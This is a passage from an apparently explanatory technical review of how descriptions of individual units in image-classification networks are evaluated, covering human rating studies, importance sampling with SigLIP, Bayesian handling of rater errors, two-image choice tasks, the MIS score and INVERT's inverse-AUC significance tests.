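About 60% of the units in each layer had a recall above 75%, meaning that more than 45 of the 60 images fitted the theme. There is some evidence that the themes were real. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, the number of units per object had a correlation of 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for telling scenes apart, and 0.54 with the object's frequency in the images. Workers who invented themes at random are unlikely to have produced that pattern.

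The 75% mark is easier to pass than it looks, though, because the same worker chooses the theme and marks the images that don't fit it. If the images show 40 dogs and 20 cats, the worker can write "dog" for a recall of 0.67 or "pet" for a recall of 1. The task includes only three images that the unit responds to weakly, all of which the worker must reject, and so few can rule out only a description that fits almost any picture.

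### One verdict on fifteen images

Bau and colleagues asked raters to judge phrases they had not written themselves. These were either labels that people had given to units in the 2014 study or labels that Network Dissection had chosen. A first group of raters judged the human-written labels, and a unit counted as interpretable only if this group accepted its label. A second group then judged the human-written labels for the interpretable units again. The last column gives the share of Network Dissection's labels that raters accepted for the same units.

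| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Human-written labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and his co-authors attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden having too few colours and textures to match what people see there. The comparison also puts Network Dissection at an unnecessary disadvantage, because every human-written label in the table had already passed one vote and the automatic labels had not. The percentages for the human-written labels therefore mostly measure how well two groups of raters agree.

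The selection of units, by contrast, may raise the percentages. It leaves out the units for which even a human-written label failed, and an automatic label probably does badly on those too. If none of them had an acceptable automatic label, the 71% in conv5 would fall to 54% of the whole layer, and the 37% in conv1 to 22%.

Each rater gave a single yes or no for all 15 images, so the percentages are shares of units and do not measure any unit's recall. A unit with lamps in 8 of its 15 images gets the same "yes" as a unit with lamps in all 15. If raters had marked each image separately, the two units would have recalls of 0.53 and 1, and the first would fall well below the 2014 study's 75% cut-off.

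Later researchers used raters to compare automatic methods. Oikarinen and Weng (2023) developed *CLIP-Dissect*, which compares a unit's activations with the scores that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, gives to each word on a list. *Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) instead has language models write a description based on the unit's most activating images. Raters in that study picked its description as the best more than twice as often as that of the strongest competing method. Judging descriptions by a unit's top images suits a method that writes them from those images, and the methods' ranking changed when raters later saw other images too.

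### What the other images would cost

Recall, unlike precision, IoU and AUC, doesn't require labels for the images on which a unit is inactive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of those labels. They paid workers 5 cents per page of 15 images, plus a 1-cent Mechanical Turk fee, so one rater's label for one image cost 0.4 cents. At that rate, having three raters label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for a single description would cost about $600. For a few thousand units, the total would approach $1 million. Three raters could label a unit's 60 strongest images for 72 cents.

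A small random sample of the inactive images is a compromise that works for common concepts but not for rare ones. If 40% of the images show animals, a sample of 100 will contain about 40 of them, enough to see that the unit doesn't respond to most animals. But most descriptions of late-layer units are about as specific as a single ImageNet class, which makes up 0.1% of the validation images. A random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no images from a given class.

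### What the strongest images leave out

Suppose a unit fires on 50 of 10,000 images. All 50 show animals, and 48 of them show flamingos. The dataset has 4,000 images with animals and 60 with flamingos.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flamingo" | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| "thing" (fits every image) | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.50 | undefined |

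The last column is the ordinary correlation coefficient between firing and the label. Recall is the only score in the table that is higher for "animal" and "thing" than for "flamingo". Extending a concept to more images can raise its recall but never lower it, so recall fails Oikarinen, Yan and Weng's formal test, which adds wrong labels.

A rater who sees 48 flamingos would write "flamingo". Suppose instead that the 50 images show 50 different animals, so that "animal" is the natural description. "Animal" still has a recall of 1 and an IoU of 0.0125, but we can't tell from either figure how the unit responds to the remaining 3,950 animal images. It might be completely inactive on them, in which case "animal" is a poor description. Or its activation might be 0.8 for all of them, 1 for the top 50 and 0 for everything else, which would make it an almost perfect animal detector with a strict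 threshold. Raters would see the same 50 images for both units, even though the correlation between the activations themselves and the label is 0.09 for the first and above 0.99 for the second.

The strongest images also depend on which dataset supplies them. The best-known demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), collected the sentences that most strongly activated single units of BERT, a widely used language model. A unit's top sentences within one collection of texts often shared a simple theme, but its top sentences in another collection could share a different one. The researchers attribute this partly to each collection covering only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. The same can happen with photographs, since a unit that responds to many kinds of animal will look like a dog detector if dogs are the only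 animals in the probing dataset. A high recall therefore describes a unit's behaviour on a particular dataset, and measuring recall again on a second dataset is an easy way to test it.

There is some direct evidence from vision that weaker activations hold information that the strongest ones do not. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2025) examines images that moderately activate the output units of image classifiers. On a synthetic dataset, these images revealed associations in the layer below that were not apparent from the strongest images. Retraining on images from the middle range also reduced the classifiers' reliance on accidental associations in real benchmark datasets. The evidence is about output units, whose intended meaning is known, so it is less informative about how to describe a unit deep inside a network.

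Some researchers deal with the problem by asking people which of two images activates a unit more, so people see at least one weakly activating image. *Beyond Top Activations* keeps the simpler question of whether an image shows the concept, but uses images from the whole dataset.

### Choosing which images to label

The score in this study is the correlation between a unit's activations and the concept labels. To compute it, one rescales each list so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, multiplies the two entries for each image and averages the products:

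correlation = (sum of rescaled activation × rescaled label over all images) / (number of images)

A few images dominate this sum when the concept is rare. If 0.1% of images show it, rescaling turns a label of 1 into about 31.6 and a label of 0 into about −0.03. An image with the concept therefore counts about a thousand times as much as an image without it if their activations are equal. Uniform random sampling wastes nearly all the labels on images that barely affect the sum.

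Oikarinen and his co-authors instead use importance sampling, which draws the influential images more often and gives each of them less weight to correct for this. Ideally, an image's probability of being drawn is proportional to the absolute value of its product. Every drawn image then contributes an amount of the same size after the correction, so the estimate varies as little as possible between samples.

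The true labels are unknown before the study, so the researchers substitute guesses from SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, scores how well an image matches a text. They mix the resulting probabilities with uniform ones:

probability of drawing an image = 0.8 × (SigLIP-based probability) + 0.2 × (1 / number of images)

They then multiply each drawn image's product by a weight, which is the image's uniform probability divided by its actual probability. An image that is 20 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling gets a weight of one twentieth. The uniform part gives every image at least a fifth of its uniform probability, so no weight can exceed five. It also lets the sample include images of the concept that SigLIP misses.

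The usual check shows people only the top images, so most of the dataset has zero probability of being sampled. Weighting cannot correct for this, because there are no answers to weight for images that people never see.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, the guided sample matches the accuracy of a uniform one with about one-thirteenth as many images. How much it helps depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The researchers drew 180 images for each of 2,048 units, without rater errors, and grouped the units by how often SigLIP scores a random image with the concept higher than one without it. The other columns give the relative error of the estimated correlation.

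| SigLIP's accuracy on the concept | Units | Error, uniform sample | Error, guided sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Even when SigLIP was close to guessing, using it to guide the sampling did no harm, probably because the sampling probabilities also depend on the unit's activations, which are known exactly. Sampling by activation alone, which needs no second model, was clearly better than uniform sampling but worse than the full method. For half the units, those in the last row, SigLIP already recognised the concept almost perfectly. The method therefore helps most with concepts on which a model could nearly replace the raters, and little with obscure ones.

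### Allowing for rater errors

Raters also make mistakes, and the researchers estimate that a Mechanical Turk worker answers wrongly about 23% of the time. This makes a simple count unreliable when the concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, one rater per image would correctly mark fewer than 40 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. A majority vote among three independent raters would lower the error rate only to 13%, still leaving about 6,700 wrong marks.

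The remedy is Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior, the probability that the image shows the concept before anyone has looked at it:

odds that the concept is present = prior odds × (0.77 / 0.23)^(number of yes answers − number of no answers)

The researchers tried two priors, 5% for every image and SigLIP's estimate for each image. The table shows the probability that results from three ratings with a prior of 5% and with a prior of 50%, which applies when SigLIP is undecided about an image.

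| Yes answers | Majority vote | Prior of 5% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

In a majority vote, two yes answers out of three are enough to count an image as showing the concept. But if the prior probability that the image shows the concept is 5%, those answers raise it to only 15%, because two people carelessly clicking yes on an ordinary image is more likely than the image showing a rare concept.

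The formula assumes that raters err independently and at the same rate on every image. Neither assumption is quite realistic, because some images are ambiguous and several people will misjudge the same one. A version with a separate error rate for each image did slightly worse in tests, possibly because even nine ratings per image are too few to estimate that rate.

To test both techniques together, Oikarinen and his co-authors collected nine ratings for each of 600 images for ten units of a ResNet-50. They used concepts for which ImageNet's labels could serve as the truth. With 180 images per description and three raters per image, the typical error in the correlation was about 25% with the uniform prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior. An estimate of a true correlation of 0.20 would therefore typically be off by 0.04 or 0.05. That is too imprecise to rank two descriptions of one unit, but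 good enough for averages over a hundred units.

In a simulation with the same error rate, uniform sampling with a majority vote needed 40 times as many ratings as the combined method to reach the same accuracy. Uniform sampling with the Bayesian correction needed 25 times as many, so most of the reduction in ratings comes from how the images are chosen. Testing one description for one unit costs $2.16.

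### How the description methods ranked

*Beyond Top Activations* applies the procedure to 100 random units in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both networks were trained to classify ImageNet images. Five methods each described every unit, and rating the resulting 1,000 unit-description pairs cost $2,160. The same study with uniform sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

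The researchers first used SigLIP, without human raters, to score eight sets of descriptions, and kept the best five. Network Dissection was not among them, with a mean correlation of 0.12 on the ResNet and 0.03 on the transformer. The transformer score is partly unfair, since the method is designed for activation maps and these transformer units give only one number per image. Its Broden labels also suit scene networks and earlier layers better.

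The finalists included INVERT and both methods from the earlier rater contests. The fourth was MAIA, in which a language model runs its own experiments on a unit. The fifth, Linear Explanations, predicts a unit's activation from a weighted sum of concepts. Here, like the other methods, it could use only one concept. The table gives the mean correlations from the human study under each prior.

| Method | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, 5% prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
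|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Describe-and-Dissect, which had done best in its own evaluation on top images, scored below CLIP-Dissect in all four columns, though only slightly in the first. The researchers attribute this to its focus on highly activating images, which makes its descriptions too specific, and they say the same of MAIA. The two evaluations also used different units and raters, and the new study gave Describe-and-Dissect a different language model, so the change of images may not fully explain the result.

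Linear Explanations came first in every column, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is less secure than it looks in the SigLIP columns. The method uses SigLIP scores to choose its descriptions, and a SigLIP prior then helps decide whether they are right. With the neutral 5% prior, the lead shrinks from 56% to 9% on the transformer and is not statistically significant on either network (p = 0.43 and 0.06). Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, barely changed the results, but two models from the same family may well share mistakes.

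A separate test avoids this circularity. For each class in a new dataset, the researchers picked the ResNet unit whose description best matched the class name and measured its inverse AUC on that class. Linear Explanations averaged 0.787 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect. On Places365, a set of scenes, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect scored almost the same (0.727 and 0.726). Linear Explanations is probably at least as good as CLIP-Dissect, and both probably describe these units better than the newer methods based on language models.

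The researchers suggest that Linear Explanations does well because it is the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. INVERT's results don't fit this explanation well. INVERT chooses the description with the highest inverse AUC, which depends on the ranking of every image in the dataset, but it was no better than CLIP-Dissect in three of the four columns. Linear Explanations may do better than INVERT because it fits the size of the activations, while INVERT uses only their order.

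All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. The scores are low partly because each description is limited to one concept. In the SigLIP-only evaluation, Linear Explanations rose from 0.24 to 0.38 on the ResNet when it could use several concepts, about 4.7 on average. The logical formulas of Mu and Andreas, with three concepts each, reached only 0.14. Some units, such as a ResNet unit that responds to both trains and invertebrates, also have no simple description. But a few transformer units scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats.

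The absolute scores are less reliable than the ranking, because changing the prior alone more than doubles the score of Linear Explanations on the transformer. The raters also agreed poorly. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for the ResNet descriptions and 0.19 for the transformer ones. On images from the ten-unit test, three of the researchers reached 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the paid workers. Better raters would therefore help, but some of the disagreement comes from vague descriptions, such as MAIA's occasional "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can check against a photograph.

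A study of this size may not need human raters. SigLIP's scores alone gave only about 15% more error than the human study with the SigLIP prior, and were as accurate as about 800 human ratings per description with the 5% prior. The main study collected 540. With that many ratings, people improve on SigLIP only when their answers are combined with its estimates. Human ratings alone become the most accurate option above roughly 1,000 per description.

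The ranking covers late layers of two networks trained on ImageNet, and the researchers expect that other methods could do better on other units. Sparse autoencoder features, for example, tend to respond to fewer unrelated things, so descriptions based on their strongest images may be more accurate. The raters were also not experts. If they cannot tell an ibex from a domestic goat, they may rate the correct description below a vaguer one, and more ratings from similar workers would not fix that.

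## Asking people which of two images activates the unit more

People may learn from examples what a unit responds to even when no short phrase describes it, and a test that relies on phrases would miss this. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) introduced a test that uses no concept words. The explanation is a set of example images, some that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. After seeing them, people choose which of two new images activates the unit more.

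### One trial

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test to compare nine networks. Each trial shows nine strongly activating reference images on one side of the screen, nine weakly activating ones on the other, and two new photographs, the query images, in the middle. The participant, who doesn't need to know what a unit is, picks the query image that better fits the strongly activating set and says how confident they are.

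To choose the images, the researchers rank ImageNet's training photographs by how strongly they activate the unit. For 20 trials, the top 180 are the references and the next 20 are the strongly activating query images. They choose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so all the strongly activating ones in the test come from the top 0.02%.

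In some trials the references are synthetic images called feature visualisations. A program makes them by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise (or lower) the unit's activation. The query images are always photographs. A unit's score is the share of choices that people get right, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Why the share of correct choices is an AUC

Suppose a participant scores each query image by how much more it resembles the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones, then picks the image with the higher score. Three strongly activating query images score 9, 7 and 4, and three weakly activating ones score 5, 2 and 1. Of the nine possible pairs of one strongly and one weakly activating image, the participant gets only 4 against 5 wrong, so the probability of getting a random pair right is 8/9.

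The AUC of these six images is also 8/9, with the resemblance as the concept score. In the formula that Oikarinen and colleagues give for the AUC, a trial with one image from each group has only one pair to count. That pair adds 1 if the strongly activating image has the higher resemblance, 0 if it has the lower, and ½ if they tie and the participant guesses. Averaged over random pairs, this gives

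expected share of correct choices = P(strong image has the higher resemblance) + ½ × P(tie) = AUC

This is a standard result in signal detection theory, which studies how well observers tell a signal from noise. Participants only have to choose the image they find more similar, without putting a number on the resemblance.

### Where the match is only approximate

Oikarinen and colleagues say the 2023 task only approximates an AUC. It differs most in its choice of images. An ordinary AUC compares the images on which a unit fires with all the others, most of which activate it moderately. The choice is easier in the 2023 task because the comparison images are those in the dataset that activate the unit least.

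A simple model gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. In this model, activation and resemblance both follow bell curves, their correlation is 0.2, and participants make no careless errors. This correlation is close to the best averages in the human study in *Beyond Top Activations*.

| Stronger image | Weaker image | Chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| top 0.015% | bottom 0.015% | 85% |
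| top 0.015% | any image at random | 70% |
| 99th percentile | 1st percentile | 75% |
| 95th percentile | 5th percentile | 68% |
| 85th percentile | 15th percentile | 62% |
| two images at random | | 56% |

The second row is roughly the AUC for a unit that fires only on its very strongest images. Replacing the random image with one of the weakest raises the result from 70% to 85%, although the unit and the participant's understanding of it stay the same.

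Careless answers have the opposite effect. If participants guess on a share g of the trials, then

share of correct choices = (1 − g) × AUC + g / 2

If the AUC is 0.90 and workers guess on a fifth of the trials, they choose correctly 82% of the time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore excluded workers who answered too quickly or failed obvious test trials. Of 133,310 trials, about 76,000 passed every check.

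The references also change from trial to trial, so participants don't judge every pair against the same concept. A unit's score is an average over several sets of references, each of which would have its own AUC.

### Photographs, synthetic images and hidden patches

Borowski and colleagues designed the test to find out whether feature visualisations help people understand GoogLeNet's units. In their first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. With only the query images and no references, they were close to chance.

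Comparing results with this control shows how much the references help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines "explanation utility" as people's accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without one. This utility was about 42 percentage points for photographs and about 32 for synthetic images.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Accuracy rose with the number of reference photographs, from 73% with a single strongly activating one to 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Even so, the researchers write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not say why.

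Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the task harder by using two copies of one photograph. They hid a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy, placing it where it reduced the unit's activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more, which requires some idea of which part of the image the unit responds to.

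Workers were right 60% of the time without references and only 66% to 68% of the time with them, whichever kind of reference they saw. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have been right 63% of the time. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low accuracy, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

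Participants in the first study could match whole photographs without knowing which feature the unit responded to. If every strongly activating image shows a dog's face, a participant can pick out another dog without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes or the whole head. The two accuracies are not directly comparable, though, because hiding a patch may change the activation only slightly, and participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more.

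### Nine networks, old and new

By 2023, image networks were far larger and more accurate than GoogLeNet. There was reason to hope that their units would also be easier to understand, since a larger network has more units and might not need to use one for several unrelated features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether this was true on networks ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some were trained on about one million images, and others on 400 million captioned images.

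The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network for the main comparison and collected answers from 30 people for each unit. Their full dataset covers 767 units. With photographs as references, all nine networks scored around 80%, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse. Synthetic references helped less than photographs in every network where they tried both.

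The result is good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but it does not rule out a small one. The researchers chose the number of units so they could detect a difference of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice. Most differences between the networks were not statistically significant.

They then repeated the test on two ResNet-50 networks with less extreme query images, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations. The references stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell nearly to chance. Units that were easy with extreme images were not necessarily easy with the less extreme ones. The researchers conclude that people have a quite limited understanding of a unit's overall behaviour.

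A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself mean that the unit responds to something different at moderate activations. In the bell-curve model, accuracy falls from 85% to 75% at the first step even though the relation between activation and resemblance stays the same. The researchers also argue that the harder test was fair because each unit's activations formed a single smooth peak, with no separate group of strong responses. A single peak is weak evidence that the unit responds to the same thing throughout, since La Rosa and colleagues found units that match unrelated concepts at different activation strengths. The two-image task can't show whether it does, because it measures whether people choose correctly but not what they think the unit responds to.

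### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) first gives each query image a resemblance score:

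resemblance = (average similarity to the strong references) − (average similarity to the weak references)

It then converts the difference between the two query images into the probability of a correct choice:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (resemblance of strong query − resemblance of weak query)))

The MIS averages this probability over 20 trials. It is a softened AUC. If α were very large, each trial would count as nearly 1 or 0, depending on which query image had the higher resemblance, and a tie would count as ½.

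The published value of α, 0.16, does not fit this formula. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so the two resemblances can differ by at most 4. The MIS could then not exceed 0.65, but the paper reports averages as high as 0.99. The researchers may have divided by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it.

The MIS agrees well with human results. Across the units from the 2023 study, its correlation with the human score was 0.80. A perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit give a noisy estimate of the human score. When scores were averaged over each network, the correlation was 0.98.

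Zimmermann and colleagues also used the MIS to make predictions before collecting any answers. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The 236 people who took the test found the high-scoring units easier than random units and the low-scoring units harder. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with existing data, since the researchers had used 5% of the older units to set α.

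They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The human study found no such relationship for photographs, but it covered only nine networks. The larger comparison depends on DreamSim predicting human choices equally well in hundreds of networks where nobody has checked this.

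Other measures do not fully support this ranking. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses automated scores for how clear, similar and varied a unit's example images look, and compares them with human judgements. Vision transformers usually score as less interpretable on these measures too, but so do smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Whether more accurate models are less interpretable may therefore depend on the measure.

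*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead asked four people and two AI models to describe what each set of four generated images had in common and rate the set's clarity from 1 to 4. The two-image task tests whether people can predict how a unit responds to a new photograph, but a rater can give a set the highest rating without being able to do this.

### Choosing correctly without knowing the concept

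A high share of correct choices shows that people can predict which of two extreme images activates a unit more, but not which concept they used to do so. Suppose the strongly activating references show flamingos and the weakly activating ones show car interiors. Participants will then choose correctly between another flamingo and another car interior whether they think the unit responds to flamingos, birds, animals or the colour pink. Distinguishing these concepts would require a weaker query image such as a heron or a pink dress. The AUC has a similar weakness for any unit that fires rarely, because an overly broad concept lowers the score only slightly.

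*Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which examines the reliability of feature visualisations, also points out that the earlier experiments selected extreme images instead of random ones. It argues on theoretical grounds that for every unit whose behaviour a person predicts correctly from a visualisation, there is another possible unit for which the same person would be wrong. Correct predictions for some units therefore don't guarantee correct predictions for others, although testing a random sample of units still gives a fair estimate of average accuracy.

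Choosing the right image may require only noticing its colour. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that even a ResNet-50 with random weights had an above-chance MIS, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined for the rest of training while the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple colour and shape detectors, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

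## Ranking labelled images by activation: the AUC of INVERT

The two-image task measures whether people can predict a unit's activation, but it doesn't produce a label. INVERT, a 2023 method by Bykov and colleagues, produces one without human participants. It ranks labelled images by how strongly they activate the unit and searches for the concept whose images rank highest.

### From a ranking to a score

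INVERT starts with one activation per image. If a unit produces an activation map, INVERT averages over the map. On the ImageNet validation set, there are 1,473 candidate concepts, made up of the 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories such as "truck".

The score for each concept is the inverse AUC. For one class, this means comparing 50 images with 49,950 others, or about 2.5 million pairs, but a single sort avoids the pairwise comparisons. Number the images from 1 for the weakest activation to 50,000 for the strongest. If no activations are tied, then

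inverse AUC = (sum of the ranks of the images with the concept − n(n + 1)/2) / (n × m)

where n is the number of images with the concept and m the number without it. In the earlier example with six animals, the dogs have ranks 6 and 4, so "dog" scores (10 − 3) / (2 × 4) = 7/8, as before. The same ranking serves every concept, and scoring a class takes only the sum of its 50 ranks.

The AUC is also the share of images without the concept that an average image with the concept outranks. When a concept is rare, many images without it can rank above an average image with it, even if the AUC is high. If a class has an AUC of 0.99, an average image of that class ranks below about 500 images of other things, ten times as many as the class contains.

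### Searching for a formula

Bykov and colleagues build formulas with a beam search like that of Mu and Andreas, but score them by inverse AUC. The search starts with 2,946 candidates, made up of every concept and its negation. If it keeps the best three formulas at each step, each further step scores 17,676 formulas.

The user can set a lower and an upper limit on concept frequency. The upper limit is 50% by default. Without it, a unit that responds less to one class than to anything else would get a near-perfect score for a label that fits 99.9% of the images, because the AUC of "NOT dog" is 1 minus that of "dog" if there are no ties. Negated concepts can still narrow a formula, as in "truck AND NOT pickup".

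### What image labels save and what they lose

INVERT needs only image-level labels, so it can use datasets without object outlines. It works for any unit that gives one number per image, including those in vision transformers, and it does not need a firing threshold. It also requires less computation, because its logical operations act on one label per image instead of a mask with tens of thousands of pixels. On 2,048 units of an object-detection network, INVERT ran faster than the mask-based search of Mu and Andreas.

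INVERT's AUC doesn't depend on where in the image the unit responds. Suppose a unit responds to open water, and most photographs of boats show water. "Boat" will get a high AUC, although boats don't activate the unit. Network Dissection would give "boat" a low score, because the pixels where the unit responds lie beside the boats. INVERT can distinguish the two concepts only if the dataset has enough images of water without boats, or boats without water.

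### When a score is better than chance

Network Dissection often gives small positive IoUs. Bykov and colleagues suspect these could arise by chance, so they attach a Mann–Whitney p-value to each label.

If a unit has nothing to do with a class, the class's 50 images are like a random draw from the ranking. Expressed as fractions from 0 to 1, their ranks are spread evenly, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.289. The average of 50 such ranks has a standard error of 0.289/√50, or about 0.041. The Mann–Whitney formula also allows for the finite number of other images:

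standard error under chance = √((n + m + 1) / (12 × n × m))

With n = 50 and m = 49,950, the standard error is again 0.041. The cutoffs for a two-sided test at the 5% level are 1.96 standard errors on each side of 0.5, so a class with an inverse AUC above 0.58 passes.

That cut-off is right for one concept chosen in advance, but INVERT reports the highest-scoring of many. If a unit were unrelated to all 1,473 concepts, about 37 of them would pass by chance with a score above 0.5. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of concepts tested. The score must then lie 4.15 standard errors from 0.5, which raises the cut-off for a single class to 0.67.

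| Images with the concept | Concept frequency | Standard error | Cut-off for one concept | Cut-off for the best of 1,473 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.041 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.3% | 0.024 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 800 | 1.6% | 0.010 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 0.004 | 0.508 | 0.518 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 0.003 | 0.505 | 0.511 |

Formulas need a stricter correction. About 100 billion can be built from three concepts, counting equivalent ones separately. Correcting for all of them would raise the AUC threshold to roughly 0.80 for a formula that fits 50 images. This is more cautious than necessary, but correcting only for the formulas that the search scored would be too lenient, because the search uses the data to select which ones to try.

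The test also depends on what "chance" means. In one version of the paper, the null hypothesis is that the activations have the same distribution with and without the concept. In another, it is that the inverse AUC equals 0.5, which is a weaker condition. If half of a class's images ranked at the very top and half at the very bottom, the inverse AUC would be 0.5, but its standard error would be about 0.07 instead of the 0.041 given by the Mann–Whitney formula. A test using that formula would therefore reject the weaker hypothesis too often.

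### Significant labels that mislead

A label can be statistically significant and still describe a unit poorly. In the last row of the table, an AUC of 0.511 passes even the corrected test, although the unit ranks an image with the concept above one without it only about 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Treating a class as a random draw of images is also unrealistic. Photographs of sharks are mostly blue, so a unit that responds to blue will probably get a significant score for sharks, even in an untrained network. A significant score rules out chance, but the unit may still be responding to something that often accompanies the concept rather than to the concept itself.

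Bykov and colleagues give an example of this. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on ImageNet can rely on Chinese watermarks, because some classes contain many watermarked photographs. INVERT gave unit 154 in the average-pooling layer of a ResNet-18 the label "African chameleon", which was significant at the 5% level. The researchers then added 100 images to the dataset, made by printing random text over random ImageNet photographs. Half of the text was in Chinese and half in Latin script. The unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an inverse AUC of 0.99.

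This is stronger evidence than a high score for an ordinary class. The photographs under the text were random, so their backgrounds cannot explain their high ranks. The unit also matters to a later decision, since its connection to the output for "carton" has one of the three largest weights, as does that of a unit labelled "box". But INVERT found the watermark only because the researchers already suspected it and made images to test for it.

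Adding a concept also requires labels for the images already in the dataset. The researchers label all the old images as not containing the new concept, which is safe when the two sets have nothing in common. Here the labels are only approximately right, because some ImageNet photographs already have Chinese watermarks. The unit's responses to those watermarks are counted as errors, so the true score may be slightly above 0.99.

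### How far a score may be from its true value

The Mann–Whitney test asks only whether a score could have come from an unrelated unit. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how far any measured score may be from the value one would get with unlimited images. For the inverse AUC, they give a margin that depends on the concept frequency ρ, the number of images and the number of concepts:

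margin = √( ln(2 × number of concepts / δ) / (2 × ρ × (1 − ρ) × number of images) )

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 50,000 images, 1,473 concepts and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.33 for a single ImageNet class and 0.08 for a concept with a frequency of 1.6%. Reducing the margin to 0.05 for single classes would require about 2.2 million images.

The guarantee for the chosen label is even weaker, because the label's true score can be up to two margins below that of the best concept on the list. For single classes, two margins is 0.66. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, so this guarantee is of no practical use for INVERT's usual setup.

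The bound is so wide because it must hold for every possible unit. A unit that separates a concept well has a more predictable score, since nearly all images with the concept rank near the top. Yan and colleagues found signs of this in the output units of a ResNet-50. With enough images, the error in the inverse AUC was much smaller for these units than in their simulated data.

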